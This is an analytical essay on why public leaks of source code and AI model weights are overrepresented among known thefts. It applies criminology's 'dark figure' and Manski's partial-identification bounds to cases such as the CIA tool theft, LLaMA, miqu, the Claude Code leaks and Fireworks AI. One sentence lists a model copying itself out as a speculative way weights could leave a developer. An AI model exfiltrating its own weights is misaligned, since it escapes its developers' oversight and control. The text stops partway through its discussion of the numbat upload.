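# Observation bias and the unknown denominator in counting software and model leaks

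## What is being counted, and why quiet thefts go uncounted

Some files stolen from software companies, AI developers and intelligence agencies end up on the internet, where anyone can download them, while others stay with the thief. Researchers have to estimate how often each happens from the thefts that have come to light, and a published file is far easier to discover than one on a thief's own server. The known thefts therefore include too many publications and too few quiet thefts. Nobody can measure the size of this bias directly, because nobody has a count of all thefts.

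On 7 March 2017, WikiLeaks announced that it held hacking tools from the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence. In its *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), completed that October, the CIA's task force concluded that an employee had copied the material in spring 2016. The agency learned of the theft from WikiLeaks about a year after it happened. If the thief had taken the data for a hostile state and not published it, the task force wrote, "we might still be unaware of the loss". It added that the same was true of the vast majority of data on the agency's "mission systems", the computers that its operational units ran outside the central IT department's control.

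The reasons were that nobody monitored what users did on the network in question, staff shared administrator passwords, and the unit had no effective controls on removable drives. Even with WikiLeaks' publications to examine, the task force could only estimate the size of the theft at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, a nearly 200-fold range. Some of its conclusions relied on evidence it would not have had if the thief had published nothing. For example, WikiLeaks had released older versions of tools although newer ones, which were easier to exploit, were in a better-protected folder. This was one of the task force's reasons for judging, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have that folder.

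This was one badly monitored network, so we can't infer from it how often a well-monitored company would miss a theft. But the case shows that whether a theft is counted can depend on whether the thief goes public. If the same employee had taken the same files and kept quiet, there might have been no case to count, by the CIA's own assessment. The assessment itself nearly stayed out of public view. Senator Ron Wyden obtained a redacted excerpt from the Justice Department after it was used as evidence in a court case over the stolen tools, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*.

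### Thefts, releases and the denominator

Source code is the human-readable text from which developers build a program. Model weights are the learned numbers that hold an AI model's abilities, and anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, contrasts weights with the know-how behind them. Someone who steals a training method still needs computing power, data and engineers to use it, while someone who steals a weight file can run the model immediately, or fine-tune it (train it further for their own purposes), without doing any research. An earlier RAND report called weights the "crown jewels" of a developer's work. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) quotes RAND researchers as saying that, in some but not all cases, having the weights lets someone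 use the full model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train.

Several related events should not be counted as weight thefts. Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, copies abilities without taking the weights. This excludes the large campaigns by six China-based firms that US agencies described in September 2026, which eSecurity Planet covered in *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). It is also not theft when a company publishes its own weights. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) lists deliberate publication as one of three ways weights could end up on outside computers, alongside theft by an intruder or insider and the more speculative case of a model copying itself out. Accidents are harder to classify. An employee who uploads source code to a public site by mistake has caused a leak, but there was no thief who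 might have kept the code private. Counting such accidents with published thefts makes publication look more common among thefts than it is.

Public release means that stolen or leaked material becomes available to anyone who looks for it. Private use means that the thief uses the material without publishing it. A known case is a theft or leak that has entered the public record. A hidden case is a theft that has not, whether or not the victim or some government knows about it. People try to work out what share of all thefts ends in public release. The numerator is the number of published thefts, and the denominator is the number of all thefts, known and hidden.

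Some cases would be hard to classify even with perfect information. Sometimes only part of the stolen material is published. By October 2017, for example, WikiLeaks had published descriptions of 35 CIA tools but only limited source code, and it claimed to hold much more. A theft can also stay private for years before the material is released, so the correct label depends on when someone checks.

The share matters because a public release gives a model to far more people than a private theft does. Anyone with suitable hardware can run publicly released weights, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A private theft adds one holder, or a few if the thief sells or shares the file. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* stresses that an attacker who has the weights can cheaply undo the safety training that keeps a model from using its dangerous capabilities. Far fewer people can do this after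 a quiet theft than after publication, but the thief may be a government with the money and staff to do a great deal with the model.

If nine in ten thefts of model weights ended in publication, someone judging the risk of poor security at an AI company could treat a theft as roughly equivalent to the company publishing the model itself. If only one in ten did, poor security would usually leave a single capable rival with a copy rather than make the model available to everyone. These two situations call for different precautions, but a list of known cases could look much the same in both.

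### From the theft to the public record

An outsider can count a private theft only after four things happen. Someone must notice that something happened, and someone must understand that the intruder took code or weights. The victim or a government must say so, and someone must record the case where a person compiling figures will find it. The recording probability of a given kind of theft is the chance that all four happen.

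Copying is hard to notice because it leaves the original in place. The Office of the National Counterintelligence Executive (2011), then a US counterintelligence body, told Congress that foreign spies who work through computer networks run relatively little risk of being detected by the companies they target. It illustrated how much easier stolen documents had become to store and carry with the case of Dongfan Chung, an aerospace engineer who passed material to the Chinese aviation industry. When he was arrested, he had 250,000 pages of sensitive documents in his house, enough to fill nearly four filing cabinets. By 2011 they would all have fitted on one cheap CD. Size still offers some protection. The CIA's investigators thought WikiLeaks did not have the better-protected folder partly because it held several terabytes, and a very large weight file would presumably be hard to steal for the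 same reason.

A company can notice a break-in without knowing what it has lost. In January 2012 a hacker who called himself YamaTough claimed that his group had source code for Norton Antivirus, a product of the security company Symantec. Symantec first replied that the group had code for only two other products. About two weeks later it told SecurityWeek that code for several Norton products and for its remote-access program pcAnywhere had been stolen in 2006. In Threat Level's *Symantec* (2012), a Wired story, company spokesman Cris Paden said that Symantec had known of an "incident" in 2006 but that it was "inconclusive" whether anyone had taken code. He told Reuters, in remarks that eWeek carried, that investigators "really had to dig way back" to connect the leaked files with a theft. So for six years Symantec had a record of the intrusion but not of a source code theft. It began contacting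 pcAnywhere customers about the risk only after the hackers came forward.

A victim that detects a theft must still decide whether to disclose it. Microsoft discovered in 2013 that a skilled hacking group had broken into its internal database of bugs in its own software, and it did not disclose the extent of the attack to the public or its customers. Four years later, five former employees described the break-in to Reuters, whose report The Star carried as *Microsoft responded quietly after detecting secret database hack in 2013* (2017). Reuters called it only the second known breach of such a corporate database, so by that count the employees' accounts doubled the known total.

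OpenAI also kept an intrusion from the public. In April 2023 it told its employees that a hacker had got into its internal messaging system and obtained details about its technologies, but the public learned of it only in July 2024, from the New York Times (Fortune, 2024). The company had told neither the public nor the FBI, on the grounds that the hacker had stolen no user or partner data, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system*. The hacker did not reach the systems that held the model code, so this was not a theft of code or weights, and the Microsoft database held descriptions of flaws rather than programs. The two cases therefore show only that large technology companies have known of serious intrusions for more than a year without telling the public.

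Even a theft that someone notices may never reach the last step, recording. A victim may confide in an investigator who never publishes, or an intelligence service may learn of a theft and classify what it knows. Public statistics then omit the theft, just as they would if nobody had noticed it.

A published theft passes all four steps more or less at once. Strangers see the files, so noticing the theft no longer depends on the victim's logs. The files show what the thief took. Whoever posted them has already announced the theft, and news reports and downloaded copies form the record. There are exceptions, since a posting on an obscure site may go unrecognised, and hackers sometimes claim files they do not have. Symantec's first, mistaken reply shows that even the victim can need a couple of weeks to confirm what has been posted. Still, the probability that a published theft is recorded must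 be close to one, while the probability for a private theft is the product of several chances, each of which may be small. Publication, the outcome researchers want to measure, therefore largely determines which thefts they see. A published share calculated from known cases alone will be too high, by an amount that depends on the gap between the two probabilities.

### The dark figure

Criminologists have worked on this problem for almost two centuries. They call the crime missing from official statistics the "dark figure", which the encyclopedia article *Statistics* describes as "undetected, unreported, unacted upon, or unrecorded crime". These categories closely match the steps above. In 1831, the Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet wrote that courts see a certain number of crimes "out of an unknown sum total" (*Research on the Propensity for Crime at Different Ages*, the 1984 English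 translation of his book). He concluded that everything people have inferred from criminal statistics is worthless unless the ratio of known to unknown crimes stays nearly constant.

Quetelet also saw that the known share differs from one crime to another. In a well-policed country nearly every murder comes to light, because people notice when someone disappears. Poisonings may more easily escape attention, and for small thefts the known share can be very low. Leaks differ in much the same way. A published leak gets noticed as a murder does, while a quiet copy can go undetected, like a poisoning mistaken for illness. A percentage based on the known cases of both therefore combines two kinds of leak that are detected at very different rates.

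Quetelet assumed a constant ratio between known and unknown crimes. The French criminal courts tried between 7,000 and 7,300 people every year and convicted 61 in every 100, and he took this regularity as a sign that the unseen crimes were just as regular. But a court system of fixed size would produce steady totals whatever happened outside it. The assumption lasted until British and American research overturned it in the middle of the twentieth century, as Haverkamp (2020) recounts in *An Overview of the Research on the Dark Figure of Crime*. Similarly, quiet thefts of software could be rising, falling or flat while the number of public leaks stays steady from year to year.

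Two of the causes Quetelet listed for crimes going uncounted concern the victim: reluctance to complain, and ignorance that any wrong has taken place. They correspond to two kinds of hidden theft. Someone other than the thief knows about an undisclosed theft but keeps quiet, while only the thief knows about an unnoticed one. The Office of the National Counterintelligence Executive described both in a report to Congress, saying that many companies do not know when someone steals their sensitive data, and that those that find out often hesitate to report it for fear of what investors, customers and employees will think. The office did not quantify either problem beyond "many" and "often". Its staff drew on intelligence reporting as well as on companies, which suggests how they could know of thefts that the victims had missed. For that reason, this section defines an unnoticed theft by what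 anyone other than the thief knows, rather than by what the victim knows.

Haverkamp divides the dark figure of crime into a "relative" and an "absolute" part. The relative part consists of offences that researchers can uncover by questioning victims, offenders or witnesses. The absolute part stays hidden even then, because the people involved do not see the act as a crime, have forgotten it or refuse to talk about it. She notes that some authors reserve the absolute part for acts that nobody noticed, and this narrower definition fits stolen files best. She also mentions a proposal to use the term "twilight figure" for crimes that the authorities know about but leave out of the statistics, which would include a theft that appears only in classified files.

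Symantec's 2006 incident falls between thefts that go unnoticed and thefts that are noticed but not reported. The company knew about the intrusion and could have reported it, but it could not have reported a theft of source code because it had not established that one occurred. A count of code thefts should therefore treat the incident as unnoticed until January 2012, although, unlike the other unnoticed cases, it left traces that someone could re-examine.

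Someone besides the thief knows about an undisclosed theft, so a disclosure law, a lawsuit, a talkative former employee or a confidential survey of victims can reveal it, as happened with the Microsoft database. None of these helps with an unnoticed theft, because the victim doesn't know it happened. It stays hidden until the thief publishes the files, talks or gets caught, or until somebody finds an overlooked trace or recognises the stolen material in use.

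## How missing cases change the ratio

Suppose that, over some period, R thefts end in public release and P thefts stay private. Let r be the recording probability for public releases and p the recording probability for private thefts. On average, the public record will then hold r × R public cases and p × P private ones. The observed odds, meaning the number of known public cases for each known private case, are therefore

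observed odds = (R / P) × (r / p)

and anyone who knew r and p could undo the distortion:

true odds = observed odds × (p / r)

*Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) uses a similar quantity for crime. Its "reporting rate" is the number of crimes in the police database divided by the true number, which nobody observes. If public and private thefts went unrecorded at the same rate, r and p would cancel and the observed odds would be right on average, however many thefts were missing. But r is probably close to one and p is probably much lower.

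In an invented example, researchers know of 12 thefts that ended in public release and 8 that stayed private, so 60% of the known cases are public and the observed odds are 1.5. If we assume for now that they have found every public release (r = 1), there were about 8 / p private thefts in total, and the true public share depends heavily on p.

| Recording probability of private thefts (p) | Private thefts, known and hidden | All thefts | True public share |
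|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 20 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 28 | 43% |
| 0.1 | 80 | 92 | 13% |
| 0.01 | 800 | 812 | 1.5% |

The values of p and r affect the share only through their ratio. If researchers had found 80% of the public releases and 40% of the private thefts, the share would again be 43%, but there would have been 35 thefts instead of 28.

Chance adds further error when the numbers are this small. Even if someone knew p was exactly 0.1, eight recorded cases could easily have come from as few as 35 private thefts or as many as 160, which would put the public share between about 7% and 26%.

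The formula also shows how better detection can create a misleading trend. Suppose companies get better at noticing intrusions, so p rises from 0.1 to 0.2, while thieves behave as before. The next count will include 12 public cases and about 16 private ones. The known public share falls from 60% to 43%, and a reader could wrongly conclude that thieves had become more secretive.

### A ceiling without a floor

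Nobody knows p for thefts of source code or model weights. The 12 and 8 known cases fit every row of the table equally well, and the public share approaches zero as p does. So with r = 1, the known cases are consistent with any public share from just above zero up to 60%.

Econometricians call a quantity "partially identified" when data and assumptions confine it to a range but don't fix a single value. The economist Charles Manski began the systematic study of such ranges in 1989, and Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, revisits one of his early examples. Researchers interview a sample of homeless people and return six months later to see how many have a home, but they can't find everyone. Suppose they interviewed 100 people and found 70 again, 35 of whom had a home. The true figure for the sample is between 35%, if none of the missing 30 had a home, and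 65%, if all of them did. The width of that range, 30 percentage points, equals the share of people who went missing. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, derives this equality for any yes-or-no outcome.

A bigger sample does not narrow the range, because it adds missing people along with found ones. Manski separates this uncertainty from sampling error, which does shrink as data accumulate. Likewise, with 1,200 known public theft cases and 800 known private ones, sampling error would hardly matter, but the public share could still be anything from near zero to 60%.

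Counting thefts is harder than the task in Manski's example in one respect, because his interviewers know how many people they failed to find. Suppose we learned that the invented example involved 92 thefts, but nothing about the 72 missing from the record. The public share would then lie between 13%, if all 72 were private, and 91%, if all 72 were public. Assuming that public releases are at least as likely as private thefts to enter the record (r ≥ p) lowers the upper end to 60%. Assuming that every public release is known (r = 1) gives exactly 13%, because all the missing cases must then be private. Without the total of 92, the lower end drops to zero under any of these assumptions, and the upper end stays at 60% only if we assume r ≥ p. That 60% limit therefore depends on an assumption about how thefts come to light, however many cases are known.

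That assumption is fairly safe because, as explained earlier, most known cases were discovered through publication. Quoting 60% as an estimate requires the much bolder assumption that r and p are equal. Statisticians call this "missing at random", meaning that a case's chance of going missing has nothing to do with its outcome. Manski considers it rarely credible for data that researchers collect by passive observation. *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records* (2023) addresses a similar problem, how to estimate the share of crimes that end in arrest when police records omit unreported crimes. It treats the gaps as non-random and uses a national survey of crime victims to model which crimes get reported. A survey of companies could do something similar for thefts that the victims have noticed.

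The more a researcher assumes, the less believable the conclusion becomes, a trade-off Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility." A researcher who could defend the assumption that at least one private theft in ten gets recorded could narrow the range in the example to 13–60%. One who assumed exactly p = 0.1 would get a single figure but would have trouble persuading others to believe it.

Epidemiologists had the same problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when deaths were conspicuous and most mild infections went uncounted. On 3 March 2020, the head of the World Health Organization said that about 3.4% of reported cases had died. In *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, Manski and Molinari (2020) argued that this was an upper bound on the true fatality rate, provided that deaths had been recorded accurately. In Italy, 12.5% of confirmed cases had died by 6 April, but they estimated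 that the fatality rate among everyone infected was between 0.1% and 8.6%. The upper figure is below 12.5% because they assumed that at least one in ten negative tests was wrong, which implied a minimum number of uncounted infections. They also assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people, which limited the number of uncounted infections and kept the lower figure above zero.

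The first of these moves also works for thefts. If reliable evidence showed at least ten more private thefts in the invented example, the ceiling on the public share would fall from 60% to 40%, even if nobody could name the victims. The second is much harder to apply. Italy has about 60 million people, and Manski and Molinari assumed that each could be infected only once. Thefts have no comparable limit, since several intruders can rob the same company, or one intruder can rob it every month. Any floor under the public share has to come from an argument about how good detection is, or from methods such as capture–recapture that try to estimate the hidden cases.

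Some statisticians think ranges like these are too wide to be useful. William Cochran helped propose a worst-case analysis of surveys with missing answers in the 1950s, but later played it down because the errors it allowed for were so large. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) makes a similar complaint about worst-case bounds on the effect of a treatment, which often can't rule out an effect of zero. Manski replies that if the credible range is wide, researchers should admit they can't draw the strong conclusion they wanted.

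For thefts, the ceiling is somewhat useful. A ceiling of 60% rules out the possibility that 90% of thefts end in publication. But the true share could still be 50% or 1%, and that uncertainty matters more to anyone worried about quiet theft by governments.

### When the ceiling is wrong

The ceiling fails if researchers miss a larger share of public releases, such as files on obscure forums, than of private thefts. Suppose that researchers in the invented example had found only 40% of the public releases but 80% of the private thefts. The true totals would then be 30 public releases and 10 private thefts, a public share of 75%. The ceiling still holds when researchers miss some public releases, as long as they miss at least as large a share of private thefts. They can't assume this if they draw cases from a source that favours private thefts, such as prosecutions of employees who took code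 to a competitor.

Overcounting private thefts also makes the ceiling too low. A researcher may list a reported intrusion as a theft of code although the intruder took nothing, or count one break-in twice because two security firms described it under different names. If 3 of the 8 private cases were such errors, 12 of the 17 real cases, or 71%, would be public.

Hoaxes work in the opposite direction. If 3 of the 12 public cases were fake, the known public share would be 53%, so 60% would still be a valid ceiling, though looser than necessary. The hoaxes would distort a simple count of public leaks more, making it a third too high.

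The ratio also depends on when it is calculated. Manski and Molinari point out that a fatality rate calculated on a given day may understate the share of patients who will eventually die, because some are still ill. Likewise, if the thieves in 2 of the 8 private cases published the files next year, the public share of the known cases would rise to 70%. The share of thefts that eventually become public could therefore exceed a ceiling calculated for the share that are public today.

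Researchers can allow for some of these mistakes without knowing which entries are wrong. Molinari describes 1995 work by Joel Horowitz and Manski, who showed that researchers can still put limits on an average when some observations are false, provided they can say how common the errors might be. If at most 2 of the 20 known cases carry the wrong label, the true public share among them lies between 50% and 70%.

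### When nobody has found a theft

Some kinds of theft, such as the theft of a leading developer's complete model weights, may have no known cases. The odds formula doesn't help then, but the absence of known cases is still some evidence of how often such thefts happen.

The usual unit is the company-year, one company watched for one year, so four companies over five years make 20 company-years. Suppose thefts occur independently at a rate of λ per company per year, and each has a probability p of being recorded. In n company-years, the expected number of recorded thefts is λnp, and the chance of recording none is e^(−λnp). This chance falls to 5% when λnp is about 3. If no thefts are recorded, the 95% upper limit on the yearly rate is therefore about 3/(np).

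With no recorded thefts in n = 20 company-years and perfect detection, the upper limit is 0.15 thefts per company per year, or roughly one every seven years. If the chance of detecting each theft is p = 0.1, the limit is 1.5 per year. At that rate, we would expect 30 thefts over the 20 company-years, and the record would still be empty about 5% of the time. With the same p, a rate of one theft per company every two years would leave the record empty 37% of the time. If p is 0.01, the limit rises to 15 per year, which excludes almost no plausible rate.

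When p = 1, this is the "rule of three", which *Missing data as data* traces to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Drug researchers use it when none of the n patients in a trial has suffered a particular side effect. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, anyone who reads that a drug caused no such side effects should ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked. The number of patients and the length of the study determine n, and the thoroughness of the search determines p, which the plain rule of three leaves out.

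Drug regulators discourage calculating how common a side effect is from the voluntary reports that doctors and patients send in after a drug goes on sale. They prefer the rule of three with trial data, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. The public record of software thefts is more like those voluntary reports than like a trial, since nobody examines every company on a schedule. To allow roughly for under-reporting of side effects, *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* recommends repeating the calculation with the observed cases multiplied by up to ten, which amounts to trying p = 0.1. Multiplying has no effect when no cases have been observed, so the allowance then has to be applied to the upper limit.

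A count of zero is stronger evidence when more people were tested, as two malaria clinics in *Freedom from infection* show. One clinic reported no cases while testing large numbers of people throughout, and the model gave a probability close to 1 that the area was free of malaria. Another clinic also went a long time without reporting a case, but it saw an average of 337 patients with fever each month and tested only one or two of them. The model's estimates for that area varied between 0 and 150 infections per 10,000 people. Most companies do not publish enough about their monitoring for an outsider to tell whether a report of no leaks reflects thorough checking or very little.

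An upper limit on the rate is also different from the probability that no theft has happened. Ecologists trying to confirm that they have eradicated an invasive species need a detection rate and a prior, the probability they gave to success before they started looking (*Invasive species eradication*). Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that a company has suffered no theft or exactly one. An empty record raises the probability of no theft from 50% to 91% if the detection rate p is 0.9, but only to 53% if p is 0.1.

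Whether the count is zero can depend on the definition of a leak. In October 2026 intruders broke into Fireworks AI, which provides AI systems and tools to more than 10,000 customers. The company at first reported no sign of unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets. After a second intrusion that month, it disclosed in November that someone had accessed some customers' datasets and incomplete model weights (林, 2026, *警惕AI資安風險*). A researcher would count this case if any unauthorised access to weights qualified, but not if only complete, usable copies did. The researcher would also have to decide whether n includes companies that host other people's models.

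These choices matter less than p does. Recording one theft instead of none raises the 95% upper limit from about 3/(np) to about 4.7/(np). For 20 company-years with perfect detection, the limit rises from 0.15 to 0.24 thefts per company per year. Lowering p from 1 to 0.1 multiplies either figure by ten.

### Different thieves in one ratio

Even a complete list of thefts could give a misleading public share, because thieves have different motives. An extortionist gets paid by threatening to publish. An employee may want to expose the company or take its code to the next job. A government that steals a model usually gains by keeping quiet. Motives also differ among criminals who steal for money. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that investigators blamed the first Fireworks intrusion on a financially motivated criminal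 group. 林 links the incident to "LLMjacking", in which criminals resell stolen access to language models and so have little to gain from giving anything away.

Suppose that the 20 cases in the invented example are all the thefts that occurred. Criminals committed 10 and published 9 of them, insiders committed 4 and published 3, and states committed 6 and published none. The overall share of 60% is now accurate, but it poorly predicts what any one group will do. It would badly mislead a company that expects a state to rob it. If state thefts doubled to 12 and nothing else changed, the published share would drop to 46%, even though no group had changed how often it publishes.

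The total can't be split by kind of thief afterwards. Manski traces this problem to a 1953 paper by the sociologists Duncan and Davis, who showed that figures for a mixed population put only loose limits on the groups within it. Suppose a researcher knows that 12 of the 20 thefts became public, and that states committed 6 of the 20 and criminals 10, but has no breakdown of the 12. States could have published anywhere from none to all 6 of their thefts, and criminals anywhere from 2 to all 10 of theirs. Researchers therefore have to record the kind of thief case by case, but often nobody knows who the thief was.

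Missing cases make the problem worse, because the chance that a case is recorded differs by group. Suppose that the 20 cases are only the known ones, that they include every public release, and that the record captures 50% of private thefts by criminals, 25% of those by insiders and 5% of those by states. These probabilities, like the case numbers, are invented.

| Kind of thief | Public | Private, known | Known public share | Assumed p | Private, known and hidden | Corrected public share |
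|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | 9 | 1 | 90% | 0.5 | 2 | 82% |
| Insiders | 3 | 1 | 75% | 0.25 | 4 | 43% |
| States | 0 | 6 | 0% | 0.05 | 120 | 0% |
| All | 12 | 8 | 60% | – | 126 | 9% |

The correction barely changes the figure for criminals, but it cuts the overall share from 60% to 9%, almost entirely because of hidden state thefts. A researcher could therefore draw fairly firm conclusions about criminals while knowing very little about thefts in general. The zero for states is weak evidence because it rests on six known cases, and a state that occasionally published what it stole might well have published none of those six.

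### Questions that do not need the denominator

The number of public leaks per year can be calculated without knowing the total number of thefts, unlike the chance that a given theft becomes public. If the 12 public releases in the example took place over six years, there were two a year, whether there were 8 private thefts or 800. An error in r still affects this rate, but only modestly. If researchers had found only 80% of the releases, the true rate would be 2.5 a year.

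The number of public leaks per year is the number of thefts per year multiplied by the share that become public. Researchers can know the number of leaks well without knowing either of the other two. In the first table, 92 thefts with a public share of 13% and 812 thefts with a share of 1.5% both produce 12 public releases. So someone can estimate the chance that a company's code will be freely available by next year without knowing how many thefts there are. If the 12 releases came from companies observed for a total of 240 company-years, the rate was 5% per company per year. The denominator here consists of companies, which researchers can count. The estimate still assumes that next year's companies and thieves will resemble past ones.

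A company that has just discovered a quiet theft also wants to know whether the thief will publish the files later. The relevant comparison group is thefts that victims discovered before any publication, tracked for some years after discovery. Publication could look more common in this group than it is, because the record omits thefts that victims discovered and kept secret. Thefts that nobody ever noticed don't bias the answer because they fall outside the group.

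Comparisons over time differ in the same way. Researchers need r to stay roughly constant to tell whether public leaks are becoming more frequent, but they need the ratio of p to r to stay constant to tell whether thieves are becoming more likely to publish. Any improvement in companies' monitoring will change that ratio.

A count of public leaks is a poor measure of security against thieves who don't publish. In the example with three kinds of thief, states account for 120 of the 138 thefts and none of the 12 releases. If companies stopped all 120 state thefts, the number of public leaks would stay the same.

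## Lists of public leaks

Public releases should be easier to count than the rest of the ratio because anyone can see the files. Among AI companies, the prominent cases are few enough to go through individually. The total still depends on what counts as a leak, and one of the most dramatic recent entries is probably false.

### The main AI cases

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with between 7 billion and 65 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up a model's weights. Meta gave the weights to researchers who applied for them and accepted a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and copies spread through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system. An approved recipient, or someone with access to a recipient's copy, most likely passed the files on, which would not have required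 breaking into Meta.

On 28 January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Users suspected a leak because its answers closely resembled those of a model that the French company Mistral offered only through its online service. Three days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak, saying that an employee of an early-access customer had released an old Mistral model. The files held a compressed version of that model, with the weights stored at lower precision.

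The next leak was of the source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which runs on a programmer's computer and sends requests to Claude models on the company's servers. Anthropic distributes the program publicly, but in a scrambled form that is hard to read. According to *Inside Claude Code*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the version published on 30 March 2026 included a "source map", a file that lets anyone turn the scrambled program back into readable source code. A developer named Shou found the map, decoded 1,900 files containing more than 512,000 lines of code, and posted them on X. The package did not contain model weights. Anthropic quickly withdrew it, but by then people had made more than 40,000 copies on the code-sharing site GitHub. The company blamed human error in packaging and said that no customer data had leaked.

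This was the second such leak in just over a year, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), so a list with only one entry for "the Claude Code leak" omits one of them. Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* that it was also Anthropic's second accident in a week. A few days earlier, two outside researchers had found nearly 3,000 unpublished Anthropic files in a data store that anyone could open. Techzine's *Details leak on Anthropic's step change Mythos model* reports that the files included a draft blog post about Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had not yet announced. Anthropic again blamed human error, this time in the settings of its content management system.

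In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 40 companies early access to Mythos so they could strengthen their security before a wider release. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private Discord chat had been using the model since the day of the announcement. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's online location using information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. Bloomberg reported that the group still had access and had not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems. Nothing in the report suggests that the group obtained the weights.

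### How the definition changes the count

| Case | What outsiders obtained | How | Open to anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Weights | Probably a licensed recipient breaking the terms | Yes |
| miqu, 2024 | Compressed weights | A customer's employee breaking the terms | Yes |
| Claude Code, 2025 | Program code | Accident | Yes |
| Mythos documents, March 2026 | Unpublished documents | Accident | Yes |
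| Claude Code, March 2026 | Program code | Accident | Yes |
| Mythos access, April 2026 | Use of the model | Unauthorised access with a contractor's help | No |

If a leak is any case where outsiders got something the company meant to keep private, there are six leaks. Requiring a public release removes the Mythos access and leaves five. Counting only source code and weights leaves four, and counting only weights leaves two. Counting only weights taken by someone who broke into the developer's systems leaves none.

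The total therefore ranges from zero to six depending on the definition, even if everyone agrees on what happened. The definitions are all valid, but they suit different questions. The accidents belong in a count of how often an AI company's code becomes freely available, but not in a study of what thieves do with stolen files.

LLaMA and miqu are harder to classify because the people who leaked them, or the people they got the files from, were allowed to have a copy but not to share it. A researcher can reasonably call that theft, but then the denominator must also include cases where a licensed recipient breaks the terms privately, for instance by giving a copy to a colleague at another company. Such cases might easily outnumber break-ins, since they require no hacking and the developer would have little chance of noticing them. A count that includes the public breaches but omits the private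 ones will greatly overstate the share of thefts that end in publication.

The share of known weight thefts that ended in publication depends heavily on whether breaches of terms count as theft. If they do, this group has three known thefts, and two of them, LLaMA and miqu, ended in publication. The third is the Fireworks AI intrusion described earlier, in which someone reached customers' incomplete model weights. If we exclude breaches of terms, only the Fireworks case remains, and the share falls to zero out of one. Even that case is doubtful, because Fireworks reported access to the weights, which does not prove that anyone copied them.

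### What incident databases collect

Few people compile lists of public leaks from scratch. Many start from a database of AI incidents, such as the monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The monitor uses software to find relevant news articles and group those that seem to describe the same event. This makes it fast and broad, but it misses events that no journalist writes about. The law requires companies to report some kinds of breach, but a breach reported to a regulator appears in a news-based database only if journalists also cover it.

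The OECD entry *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* shows how grouping can go wrong. It combines the accidental release of Claude Code with Anthropic's accusation that Chinese firms had used networks of accounts to extract Claude's capabilities through distillation. Someone counting from the title would record one model theft and one source code leak, but the entry describes an accidental release and no theft of weights. Its AI-generated explanation of why it counts as a "hazard" concerns a third matter, a dispute over military use of Claude that led to a court injunction.

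In the same explanation, the database classifies the event as a hazard because an AI system could plausibly cause harm but had not yet done so. That scheme suits a chatbot that gives dangerous advice or a car that fails to brake, but a stolen weight file on a foreign server may harm nobody for years, or may do harm that nobody connects with the theft. So even if journalists heard about quiet thefts as often as public leaks, a database organised around harm might leave out more of the thefts.

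News coverage also favours well-known companies and material that reporters can inspect. Four of the six cases in the table involve Anthropic, and three of those happened within about a month. Anthropic may have had more leaks than usual that spring, but its models were also attracting a great deal of attention. Fortune had already reviewed the exposed Mythos documents, so it was well placed to treat the next leak as part of a story. A similar mistake at a small company might have produced a short post on a security blog, or nothing. We can't tell from the list how much of the cluster is due to Anthropic's security and how much to the attention it was getting.

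Headlines can mislead too. According to Fortune's headline, the Discord group had "leaked" Mythos, but the article describes people using the model without permission. A compiler who relied on headlines would wrongly group the case with the LLaMA leak.

Another problem is that many articles may go back to a single source. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews at OpenAI and Anthropic, and other outlets retold the story within a day. The reviews used a five-level scale from RAND for how well a developer protects its weights. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) put both companies "at or just below" level 3, while *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) put them below it. Both articles retell the same report, which Reuters said it could not verify.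 Anyone who treats each article as separate confirmation will be too sure of the finding and, where the articles describe a leak, may count it twice.

### The numbat upload

The cases so far were real events that were hard to classify, but it was unclear whether a Hugging Face upload on 1 November 2026 was a leak at all. An anonymous user, burner22, posted *numbat*, which its description called an unfinished version of Anthropic's next Mythos-class model, copied during training. It supposedly had about 14 trillion parameters, in 772 files totalling 7.72 terabytes. If genuine, this would have been by far the most serious public leak of model weights to date.

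Other users soon challenged it as a fake. As of early December, neither Anthropic nor an outside tester appears to have confirmed that the files are genuine, and it seems to be still unknown who made them or how. But the evidence burner22 offered is weak enough to judge without answering those questions.

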